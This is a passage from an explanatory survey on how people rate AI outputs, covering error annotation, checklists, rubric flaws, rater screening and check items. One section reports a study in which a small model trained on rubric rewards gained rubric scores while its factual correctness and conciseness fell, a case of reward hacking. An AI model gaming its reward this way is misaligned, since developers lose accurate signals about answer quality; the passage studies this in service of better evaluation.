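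The middle rows show that most of the change between the first and last rows came from switching raters, not from marking errors. When professionals replaced crowd workers on the same 0–6 scale, the ranking became nearly the same as the MQM ranking. It hardly changed when other professionals marked errors instead of giving overall scores. Part of the professionals' advantage may be lower noise, because they rated each segment three times and the crowd workers only once. One of the German human translations was a deliberately free paraphrase, and the researchers think that crowd workers ranked it low because they preferred literal translations, which are easier to check.

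Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM still adds something because it separates human from machine translations by a wider margin. The two methods use different scales, so the margins need to be compared as shares of each method's full range of system scores. For Chinese to English, the gap between the worse human translation and the best machine translation was 58% of that range under both methods. For English to German, it was 27% under MQM and 20% under overall scores, a modest gain.

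The methods differed more on single segments, where the two professional groups' scores had a correlation of only about 0.5. For a developer who trains a reward model on individual judgments, this disagreement matters more than the ranking of ten systems. The experiment can't show which method was right about a given segment, because the researchers treated the MQM scores as the standard.

A shared scheme does not make raters notice the same errors either. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) repeated an earlier MQM evaluation of English-to-German translations with ten different professionals, all experienced with MQM. The new raters marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the earlier raters had marked 3.37 on the same texts. The two groups still put 74 of 78 pairs of systems in the same order. Raters can therefore largely agree on rankings even when they differ so much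 in strictness that their scores can't be compared. Kocmi and colleagues also estimate that an MQM rating can cost about ten times as much as an overall score.

### Checklists and agreement

Qin and colleagues compared the two methods with the same raters. Three experts in language processing judged answers from five models to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with a checklist. For every pair of answers to the same instruction, the researchers worked out whether each expert's scores favored the first answer, favored the second or tied. They then measured how often the experts reached the same result:

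| Instructions | Kappa with overall scores | Kappa with checklists |
|---|---|---|
| Easier (25) | 0.241 | 0.537 |
| Harder (25) | 0.302 | 0.493 |
| All (50) | 0.284 | 0.532 |

Agreement nearly doubled with the checklist, but the experts always used it after giving their overall scores. The researchers chose this order to keep the checklist from influencing those scores. By the time the experts used the checklist, they had already read and judged every answer once, which alone could have raised agreement.

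The comparison has no reference labels, so it doesn't show that the experts became more accurate. Part of the gain in agreement may come from having less to judge. The checklists cover what the instruction explicitly required, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out truthfulness and harmlessness. Ten hotel reviews of the right length would pass even if the summary misrepresented them in a way no question covered. Improving a rubric can also raise agreement without raising accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but not with people, so it treats these as separate outcomes.

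Physicians often disagree even when they apply yes-or-no criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of judgments were "met", physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is just under 0.4. OpenAI's original analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%.

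A few bad criteria or harsh physicians did not account for the disagreement. The choice of criterion explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, and removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded (28.0% of cases) than when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). Uncertainty in the medicine itself made almost no difference (13.4%). A developer might therefore gain more from fixing the test questions than from rewriting the criteria, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

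No physicians in this dataset judged the answers without a rubric, so it can't show whether the criteria helped. The later version has the same limitation. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a presentation for clinicians, reports that at least three physicians adjudicated each example in the new test over three phases of review. Adjudication gives each example a settled label but doesn't measure how often physicians would agree independently.

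### What an overall score leaves out

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) investigated which faults an overall score reflects. One group of crowd workers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models of the time. A second group marked the same texts for ten types of error, such as factual mistakes, refusals of reasonable requests and information that contradicted the request.

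The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less, so a developer who collected only overall scores could easily miss them.

Some of that difference may be an artifact of how inconsistently raters marked factual errors. They agreed much less on factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected measure) than on refusals (0.94). When raters mark an error unreliably, its estimated effect on the score shrinks, even if those who notice it penalize it heavily. The developer must also decide how much a factual error *should* lower the score, and separate questions at least record the error so that the developer can choose its weight.

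The error marks also had problems. Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a text less true. The researchers suspect a halo effect from a poor first impression.

Tone also affected how well raters spotted errors. The researchers instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowd workers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the text was assertive. The cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones by the researchers' count, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet crowd workers reported more errors in them. These raters were asked directly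 about facts, but a confident style still misled them. To avoid this, they would probably have needed time and a reason to look the facts up.

### When summing cancels errors

In some studies, raters appear to agree more on an overall score than on individual criteria. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings of 631 German students' written answers to economics and medical problems. Two to five trained raters scored each answer on a list of criteria. The researchers report higher agreement on a "holistic" score than on most of the criteria.

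The raters never made a holistic assessment, however. The researchers calculated the score by averaging the criteria. The results are therefore evidence about averaging, not about whether people judge wholes better than parts. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the average and for the criteria that went into it:

| Task | Average of criteria | Least agreed criterion | Most agreed criterion |
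|---|---|---|---|
| Economics: energy-saving nudges | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Economics: pilots' strike | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Economics: startup location | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Economics: wind park | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Medicine: breathing problems | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Medicine: declining vision | 0.57 | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Medicine: spider bite | 0.71 | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Medicine: ear infection | 0.75 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

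In economics, raters agreed on the average at least as well as on any single criterion. Many of those criteria required interpretation, such as how coherent the argument was. In medicine, raters agreed better on some single criteria than on the average. Most of these were about whether the student had mentioned a particular diagnosis, symptom or treatment.

Two raters can give an answer the same overall score while disagreeing on many of the criteria. Suppose they apply ten equally weighted criteria, and one says yes to the first seven while the other says yes to the last seven. Both give the answer 7 out of 10, but they agree on only four criteria. If the first rater is right about all ten, the second has reached the correct total with six wrong judgments.

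This is harmless if the developer needs only the total, and averaging often does make totals more accurate. If a rater's errors on *n* equally weighted criteria have the same variance, σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With ten criteria and independent errors (ρ = 0), the typical error in the average is 32% of the typical error on one criterion. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, it is 53%, and adding more criteria cannot bring it below about 45%. The halo effect produces this kind of correlation. A rater who trusts a confident answer will tend to overrate its accuracy, completeness and relevance, and averaging the scores does not remove that shared error.

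Summing also does little to improve accuracy when a rubric has few criteria or when answers are close in quality. Qin and colleagues had crowd workers answer the same checklists as the experts, with three workers voting on each question. The workers' votes matched the experts' 84% of the time. But when the researchers used the totals to pick the better of two answers or declare a tie, the workers matched the experts only 51.6% of the time. Many answers differed by at most two questions, so one mistake could turn a tie into a win. The experts' work on the 50 instructions cost $1,416, compared with $187.50 for the crowd workers'.

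An overall judgment that raters make directly is not calculated from their other scores. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were in form, in meaning and overall. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.61 for form, 0.33 for meaning and 0.37 overall, so they agreed only slightly more on overall similarity than on meaning. They were judging similarity rather than quality, but the result doesn't support the idea that raters generally agree more on an overall judgment than on its parts.

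### When strengths hide a serious fault

Summing points can also let an answer's strengths outweigh a harmful fault. Under the burn rubric, an answer that does everything right but also recommends butter earns 12 of 18 points (67%), while an answer that recommends only cool water earns 10 (56%).

Some rubrics therefore limit how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

- *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria.
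- Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, report how often a model reaches a minimum score on all four turns of a conversation. One weak turn fails the whole conversation.
- OpenAI's rubric for Reddit summaries capped the accuracy score of any summary that added a claim.

Capping the score of any answer that gives harmful advice would catch the butter advice, but requiring a minimum number of criteria would not, since the answer meets plenty of others. However, strict rules like these lose the protection that averaging gives against raters' mistakes. Suppose a four-turn conversation passes only if every turn passes. If all four turns deserve to pass and a rater judges each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, the conversation passes only 81% of the time.

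### Scoring by rubric or comparing directly

The most direct test of whether expert rubrics help people recognize better AI answers found that they did not. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience for 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favor. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality, which the researchers set by instructing it to show more or less depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

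Lawyers alternated from task to task between scoring three answers with a rubric that other legal experts had written and comparing three answers in pairs without a rubric. Their direct comparisons favored the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores favored it 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Each rubric score took a median of 4.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 minutes for each comparison.

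Much of that advantage may come from length, because the better answers also tended to be longer. The researchers regenerated some of the weaker answers to reverse which answer in the pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over guessing was associated with length. Without the share associated with length, the comparisons would have been right roughly 56% of the time, close to the rubric's result. This adjustment may correct too much, since a legal answer that covers more exceptions has to be longer.

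The test also changed two things at once. Lawyers who used the rubric saw one answer at a time, while the others saw two side by side, and people often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each alone. No lawyers gave a single overall score or compared two answers using the rubric. The problem may also lie in these particular rubrics, since answers of different levels earned the same points on a given criterion about three-quarters of the time. Yang and colleagues note that rubric scores can still explain why an answer did badly, which a preference alone can't.

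A developer can combine criteria with an overall judgment. Kocmi and colleagues had raters highlight each error as minor or major, without classifying it further, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. These raters were translators or bilingual speakers without specialist MQM training. Their overall scores matched the earlier MQM ranking on 74 of 78 pairs of systems, as many as the experienced MQM raters' scores did. Scores calculated from the same raters' highlights matched it less well, even though the MQM ranking came from adding up marked errors. A formula counts one mistake twice if it affects two words, and it penalizes a long passage for having more room for errors. A person who has just marked the errors can allow for both problems. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar combination for legal work, with lawyers using a rubric to inform a direct comparison, but they have not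 tested it.

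## What happens when the rubric itself is wrong?

If a rubric is wrong, raters who apply it carefully will agree with one another and choose the wrong answer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". One answer asks for the missing interest rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total. The first answer won under a rubric written by human experts, which required recognizing that the rate was missing, while the second won under a rubric written by a language model, which checked the calculation.

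### Adding one criterion

The invented rubric below shows how this can happen. Suppose the second answer says that 120,000 at 3% a year grows to about 291,000.

| Criterion | Weight | Asks for the rate | Assumes 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a final amount | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| States the interest rate used | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Score on these three** | **9** | **2 (22%)** | **9 (100%)** |
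| *Added:* asks for any missing figure the calculation needs | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| **Score on all four** | **17** | **10 (59%)** | **9 (53%)** |

Raters would hardly ever disagree about these criteria, so agreement would be close to perfect with either version, although the winner changes.

The new criterion's weight matters as much as its wording. The second answer currently leads by seven points, so a criterion worth five would still leave it ahead, 9 to 7. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) points out that a plain weighted sum can't express prerequisites or overrides. Here, an override could give no points for an amount based on a guessed rate.

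It is also debatable whether the first answer should win, since some users would rather have a rough figure with the assumption stated. Whoever writes the fourth criterion decides this for every rater who uses the rubric.

### The same raters with two sets of rubrics

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the source of a rubric matters to human raters. They took a random 100 of their 1,147 pairs of answers and recruited two people with experience of evaluating language models. Each person chose the better answer under two conditions, once with human-written rubrics and once with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Gemini also judged the pairs under both conditions:

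| Who judged | Accuracy with human-written rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

The researchers took the pairs and their reference labels from existing collections such as HelpSteer3. They don't mention relabeling any of them, so any mistake by the original raters counts as the right answer here.

Two experts separately drafted yes-or-no criteria for each human rubric from the user's request alone, without seeing either answer, so the first drafts were not written to fit those labels. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts and kept only the criteria that had consensus. The team also spot-checked some rubrics against other answers to make sure they could separate good from bad. In the savings example, all the human criteria concern the missing rate, which is where the two answers differ. A careful author could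 have foreseen that from the request, but an author who had seen the answers would probably have written much the same criteria.

The gap of 31 points is too large to come from chance in the choice of pairs, since the margin of error on the difference is roughly 11 points with 100 pairs. But two raters are too few to show how much raters vary. Others might ignore a rubric that seemed wrong to them, or follow it even more strictly. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the two raters agreed or which rubrics they used first.

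The raters also didn't judge any pairs without a rubric, so the study can't show whether the human rubrics helped them or the Gemini rubrics misled them. The study did test model judges without one. On the full set, Gemini 3 Flash was right 56.4% of the time with no rubric, 58.0% with its own rubrics and 85.3% with the human ones. All seven models tested this way did at least slightly better with their own rubrics than with none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, warns that model-written rubrics may do more harm than having no rubric. That wasn't true on average for these models, but it could be true for people, who may judge better without a rubric than the models do.

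The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers kept only difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was better formatted, more confident or at least 1.5 times as long. A rubric that rewards these features will do especially badly on such pairs.

### Omissions, weights and easy points

Missing criteria account for some of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only two randomly chosen criteria from each human rubric, it was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% when it had up to eight. Model-written rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and more than half of their criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics.

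The omissions were worst on safety questions, where the better answer was often a refusal. DeepSeek V3.2 chose correctly on 34% of these pairs with no rubric, 31% with a rubric it had written and 95% with the human-written rubric. Its rubrics apparently left out the same consideration that it missed when judging. Having the same model write and apply a rubric may therefore do nothing to correct for what that model misses.

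Bad weights are harder to see, because every criterion can look sensible on its own. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 60 rubrics that experts had written for two tests of AI agents. For each task, GPT-5.5 played five experts and voted on which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that the researchers could score, the less essential criteria tended to have the heavier weights. On average, an answer that failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight would have kept 95% of the points. But because one model played all five experts, some of these mismatches may be its mistakes rather than the rubric writers'.

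Rubric writers also tend to give points for what is easy to list. For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Scale AI trained a small language model to score well on automatically generated medical rubrics. Three stronger models then compared its answers with those it had given before training. They chose the new answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but chose the old answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On 7-point scales, the training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

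Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics covered. About 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The rubrics that physicians wrote for HealthBench have a milder imbalance (76% and 23%). However, the study did not isolate this cause, and all its judges were models.

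*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) found a similar pattern with human readers. Three undergraduates used a 100-point rubric to score 24 model-written Korean essays and six by students. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, mostly for formal features and organization. The students' essays came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, where the readers agreed only weakly. Dropping the criteria with low agreement would have removed the ones on which the students did best.

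### Who writes rubrics, and who checks them?

Developers usually choose experts to write rubrics, but a rubric can also contain its writer's mistakes or personal rules. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), dietitians wrote criteria for advice to a patient with Crohn's disease. One criterion required the answer to recommend drinking half an ounce of fluid per pound of body weight. If that rule is wrong for a particular patient, raters who apply it will penalize better advice, and those without medical training have no way to notice.

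Projects use several kinds of check:

- For *LexRubric* (2026), a set of legal questions, experts first agreed on common standards. Three different experts then worked on each question in turn, at $44.10 to $73.50 each, or about $130 to $220 per question.
- For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), reviewers audited the evidence for the criteria, and two others settled disputes. Physicians with a direct conflict of interest could not take part in the final decision on a criterion.
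- For *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, a second expert marked each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree", and agreed with 93.9% of them.

The PRBench figure shows that experts accept one another's criteria, but they might not have written the same ones themselves. A reviewer who reads a sensible list may not notice what is missing. *TN-Eval* (2025) has a similar limit. Five therapists agreed fairly well on how important each item was in a rubric for therapy notes (Fleiss' kappa 0.68), but the researchers had drafted the items with one of those therapists.

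Very few studies report how often experts working separately write the same criteria. Zhang and colleagues had two independent drafts of every rubric but did not report how much the drafts overlapped. Szymanski and colleagues had five dietitians and five math teachers each write criteria alone for the same three scenarios in their field, but the analysis was qualitative and compared experts as a group with lay users and models. Experts drew on professional standards, lay users cared more about layout and clarity, and models mostly restated the request in general terms.

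Having a model write a rubric several times gives some idea of how much the choice of author could matter. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a model wrote three rubrics for each coding task. The three sets were almost the same length, averaging between 10.4 and 10.5 criteria per task, but the score of the same piece of code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments with one rubric. A developer who repeated only the judging would have thought the scores were very stable.

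Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, compared physicians' rubrics with those of newer models on 105 HealthBench questions. They had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its answers to meet every criterion in a model-written rubric, then scored the edited answers on the physicians' rubric. Edits based on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics did not improve scores on the physicians' rubric, and edits based on Claude Opus 5's improved them only slightly. But edits designed to fail one rubric usually lowered the score on the other substantially. The model-written rubrics were therefore more useful for detecting that an answer had become worse than for improving it.

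Skalnes and colleagues also show why a single overlap figure would be hard to interpret. The overlap they measured between the two sets of criteria was about 0.5 under one definition of a match and 0.1 under a stricter one. If two dietitians both asked for "less sugar" but set different limits, their criteria would overlap completely or not at all, depending on the definition.

### Keeping an overall judgment beside the rubric

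The main argument for also asking raters which answer they prefer overall is that people can recognize faults they did not think to list. Participants in Szymanski and colleagues' study changed or added criteria after seeing actual answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may recognize persuasive force or good strategy without being able to define it in advance. In the savings example, a rater could correctly give the second answer full marks on the three-criterion rubric and still record a preference for the first. That conflict would alert the developer to the missing criterion. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, too, the decline in quality showed up only when the judges did not use the rubrics.

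But an overall judgment can also bring back the preferences that the developer wrote the rubric to exclude. When Yang and colleagues made the weaker legal answer longer than the better one, the lawyers' preference for the better answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so they chose the weaker answer more often than not. Some of the added text may have been useful, which would make their choice more reasonable. The lawyers also weren't simply choosing the longer answer, since the better answer was longer in 99.3% of the original comparisons and they preferred it in only 70.3%.

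A correct rubric does not fully keep such preferences out either. Zhang and colleagues describe a model judge whose rubric required complete replacement code. The judge identified one answer as failing this requirement but still chose it for its better explanation of the problem.

It therefore seems best to keep the overall preference separate from the rubric score and record a short reason for it. When the two conflict, the guideline's owner can look at the reason. The rubric needs another criterion if the rater preferred the first answer because nobody knows the interest rate, but it may be working as intended if the rater preferred an answer because it looked more thorough. Raters don't always know what swayed them, so the developer could also include some pairs in which the worse answer is longer.

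A preference that a rater gives before applying the rubric is better for finding the rubric's faults, because the rubric has not yet influenced what the rater notices. A preference given afterwards may be better informed, but a rater who has just checked the arithmetic is less likely to ask where the 3% came from.

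## Do qualification tests find better raters?

In the translation study by Freitag and colleagues, switching from crowd workers to professionals changed the ranking of systems much more than switching from overall scores to marked errors. The choice of raters can therefore matter more than the rating method. Developers can choose raters by their record or credentials, or test them before hiring.

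### What each filter can detect

The easiest filter to apply is a worker's record on a crowdsourcing platform. Amazon Mechanical Turk records the number and percentage of a worker's tasks that clients have approved. A low approval rate can reveal careless work, but a high one shows only that earlier clients accepted the work, and they may not have checked it.

Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, gave two language tasks to workers with different records. In groups with approval rates below 99%, fewer than a quarter of workers scored at least 80 out of 100 on the first task, finding every mention of two people or things in a document. Among workers with higher rates, those with more approved tasks did better. This may be partly because experienced workers turn down tasks they would do badly, since more people gave the task back in the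 groups that scored well. On the other task, rating how positive a text was, accuracy did not rise steadily with experience. Forum posts also suggest that workers need a little over two months of mostly badly paid work to reach 5,000 approved tasks, a common requirement.

A language or knowledge test can show whether candidates understand the material. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) had candidates answer ten background questions on each research paper before judging videos about it. The researchers set a pass mark that balanced strictness against keeping enough raters. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) instead used 46 contractors, paid $35 an hour, who each had at least a BSc in the subject of the documents they graded. Developers need to verify such credentials, because Wessling, Huber and Netzer found that a large proportion of people in paid Mechanical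 Turk studies claim a false identity or activity to qualify. Raters with real expertise may still not know how heavily the guideline penalizes a small error in a clear explanation.

A trial task can detect that problem, because candidates do a sample of the work and the developer compares their judgments with reference labels. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 native English speakers with approval rates above 99% took a paid trial in marking errors in model outputs, and 50 went on to the main task. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a test of Russian-language models, a supervisor read the candidate's comments whenever a score differed from the reference answer. Comments can show whether the candidate misread the guideline or had a good reason to disagree.

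A longer paid trial can also show whether people keep working carefully once the job becomes tedious. It's the most expensive screening method because the developer pays for many hours of work from people it won't keep.

### Twelve raters out of 200

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) used several of these filters to find people who could evaluate summaries. They recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, each with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples, then judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary also appeared in the article. The researchers used their own ratings as the reference labels. Workers who made at most one mistake could continue to a trial of about an hour, in which they scored 40 summaries on how well each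 captured the important information.

| Stage | Workers remaining |
|---|---|
| Started | 200 |
| Passed an attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake on the test | 26 |
| Finished the longer trial | 12 |

The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12. It was cheap partly because the test paid only about $2 an hour.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 a new task, comparing the information in pairs of summaries, and eight completed it. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.534. Among 276 workers who had been screened only on their platform history and had not taken the test, it was 0.080, barely above chance. Most of those workers did only a couple of items each, so they had less practice, but excluding the ones who had rushed or done fewer than three items hardly changed the figure.

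Higher agreement did not mean higher correctness. On a random sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the screened workers' scores and experts' scores was 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be substantially negative or substantially positive. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' scores, so the experts' scores were not just noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their process does not guarantee correctness and may need an additional check for it.

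One reason may be that only the short test measured accuracy. Workers passed the longer trial just by finishing it. One of the 12 submitted most of the trial's tasks in less time than people usually need to read the article.

### Screening, training or paying more

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015), in *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, compared three ways to get better work from Mechanical Turk:

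- **Screening:** workers took a reading comprehension test.
- **Training:** workers saw examples and had to pass practice items before starting.
- **Incentives:** workers earned double pay when their answer matched the majority's.

The tasks included counting people in pictures, rating the sentiment of tweets and picking the odd one out of five words. Screening and training generally improved quality, and bonuses helped least. Adding a bonus to screening or training brought no statistically significant improvement. Combining all three gave the best results on the picture and sentiment tasks.

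As with gated instruction, workers who failed the practice items never reached the paid task, so the training was also a qualification test. The bonus rewarded workers for guessing others' answers, which are not always right.

Adam, who led a university class discussion of the paper, noticed that the usual filter of 95% approval and 100 completed tasks seemed to do harm. On all three tasks in the main experiment, workers who passed it did worse than workers recruited with no requirements. Adam wondered whether newcomers were more enthusiastic. Kummerfeld's results suggest that the filter might not help because a 95% cutoff admits many workers from the groups that did poorly. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* also cites observations that the 95% cutoff no longer protects quality.

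Incentives can also change who stays without changing how well anyone works. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) had 1,134 workers check image descriptions, each randomly assigned to a strict or a lenient standard. The researchers rejected work if a worker's accuracy on recent check items fell below 96% (strict) or 70% (lenient). Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, with no significant difference. But where workers could see the 96% cutoff and their own score, 200 of 267 stopped working once they fell below it.

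### Educated insiders and outside raters

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups of raters on 209 pairs of answers from a model by the Chinese developer Baichuan. The internal raters were highly educated and had been through several rounds of specialized training. The external raters came from the general public. Both groups chose the better answer in each pair or called a tie.

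The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred one output and the other called a tie. A developer who only needs to know which output is clearly better might gain little from the more expensive group. But the pairs had no reference labels, so the result doesn't show which group was right when they differed.

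Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, chosen mainly because the two groups had disagreed on them. The internal group matched GPT-4 on 64% of these pairs and the external group on 44%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because the groups agreed on some of the pairs.) The internal raters may have been more accurate, or they may have shared more of GPT-4's preferences, such as for a certain style of explanation.

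In their main text, Yan and colleagues treat the gap between GPT-4's 64% and the 70% agreement between the two human groups as a sign that AI feedback is less consistent with expert judgment than human feedback is. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4 because the 64% comes from pairs selected for disagreement.

The study also doesn't show whether education or training caused the difference, since the internal raters had both. Separating the two would require four groups of raters (with a degree and the training, with only one of them, and with neither), all judging the same pairs against reference labels.

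### What ten items can tell you

Even with perfect reference labels, a short test makes many mistakes. Suppose 100 people apply for a job as raters. Thirty are good and judge 80% of items correctly, and 70 are weak and judge 60% correctly. The test has ten items and a pass mark of 8. If each item is an independent trial, a candidate with accuracy *p* passes with probability

$$\sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

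A good rater has a 68% chance of passing, and a weak one has a 17% chance. About ten of the 30 good raters fail, and about 12 of the 32 people who pass are weak.

The table shows how the result changes with the pass mark and the length of the test:

| Test | Good raters who pass (of 30) | Weak raters who pass (of 70) | Average test score of those who pass | Their accuracy at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
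| 10 items, pass mark 7 | 26 | 27 | 79% | 70% |
| 10 items, pass mark 8 | 20 | 12 | 86% | 73% |
| 50 items, pass mark 35 | 29 | 7 | 79% | 76% |

Without a test, average accuracy would be 66%, so even a ten-item test helps. Lowering the pass mark from 8 to 7 admits six more good raters but also 15 more weak ones. The 50-item test keeps nearly all the good raters and rejects nine-tenths of the weak ones.

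People who pass a test also tend to do worse afterwards than they did on the test, because the pass mark selects for luck as well as skill. With ten items and a pass mark of 8, the new raters average 86% on the test and 73% at work, even though they are just as careful. A developer that quoted the test score as the team's accuracy would overstate it by 13 points. It would need to test the raters it hired on new items to get an accurate figure.

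The test in *A Needle in a Haystack* allowed only one mistake in 18 judgments. If mistakes are independent, a candidate who is right 80% of the time would pass about 10% of the time, but one who is right 90% of the time would still fail more than half the time. A cutoff this strict is reasonable when candidates are plentiful and testing is cheap, but it is expensive when the candidates are physicians.

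Larger samples of work can predict later accuracy quite well. Hata and colleagues studied workers who wrote questions and answers about images, and used each worker's first five tasks to predict their accuracy at the end of the project. The predictions were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for assuming that everyone would perform at the average. Each task had 14 question-answer pairs, so each prediction was based on 70 pairs. The researchers tested the predictions only on workers who completed at least 200 tasks, which excluded those who quit early. Other workers judged accuracy by majority vote.

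### Selecting people who share the researchers' opinions

A test can measure the wrong thing even if it is long enough. InstructGPT's screening, for example, compared candidates' rankings of answers with the researchers' own. If some of the researchers' rankings reflect taste, the test favors candidates who share it, and the developer may later mistake the chosen raters' agreement for evidence that its judgments are widely shared.

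A qualification test can select the less accurate of two raters if it also scores them on matters of taste. Suppose a test has ten pairs of answers and a pass mark of 8. In six pairs, one answer contains a factual error. In the other four, the answers differ only in length, and the researchers count the shorter one as correct. A candidate who catches all six errors but prefers longer answers scores 6 and fails, while one who misses two errors but prefers shorter answers scores 8 and is hired.

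Kummerfeld raises a similar concern that trial tasks may produce a biased sample of workers for subjective work. With a large enough sample, researchers could give more weight to underrepresented groups, but that would not help if the test had excluded a group completely.

The objection is much weaker when anyone can check the answers, because selecting people who match the reference labels means selecting people who are right. The same is largely true when a developer wants raters to apply a written rule, if the rule determines the answer to every item on the test.

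A developer can therefore score checkable items and matters of taste separately and use only the checkable ones to decide who passes. In the example, the first candidate would score 6 out of 6 and the second 4 out of 6. The developer could still use the four pairs that differ only in length to check whether the people hired have a reasonable mix of preferences. But to find people who judge stories well, a developer still has to rely partly on somebody's opinion of what good judgment is.

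## How is quality kept up once rating is under way?

Raters who pass a qualification test may tire, hurry or slip into their own habits over the following weeks, so developers keep checking their work as it arrives. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, separates checks that compare a rater with other raters from checks that compare a rater with labels that experts have already agreed on. Only the comparison with expert labels measures accuracy.

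### Check items

A check item looks like any other item, but the developer already knows the answer. Suppose one item in 20 is a check item, and each asks which of two answers is better. If the developer investigates anyone who gets fewer than 13 of the first 20 check items right, this catches 87% of raters who choose at random and wrongly flags 3% of those who are right 80% of the time. But a rater needs 400 judgments to reach 20 check items. By then, a rater choosing at random has added 380 worthless labels, unless the developer holds back each rater's work until the check items are scored.

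Raters also must not be able to recognize the check items. Some projects ask questions such as "What is the third word on this page?" Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, point out that people can easily spot such a question, answer it and click carelessly through the rest.

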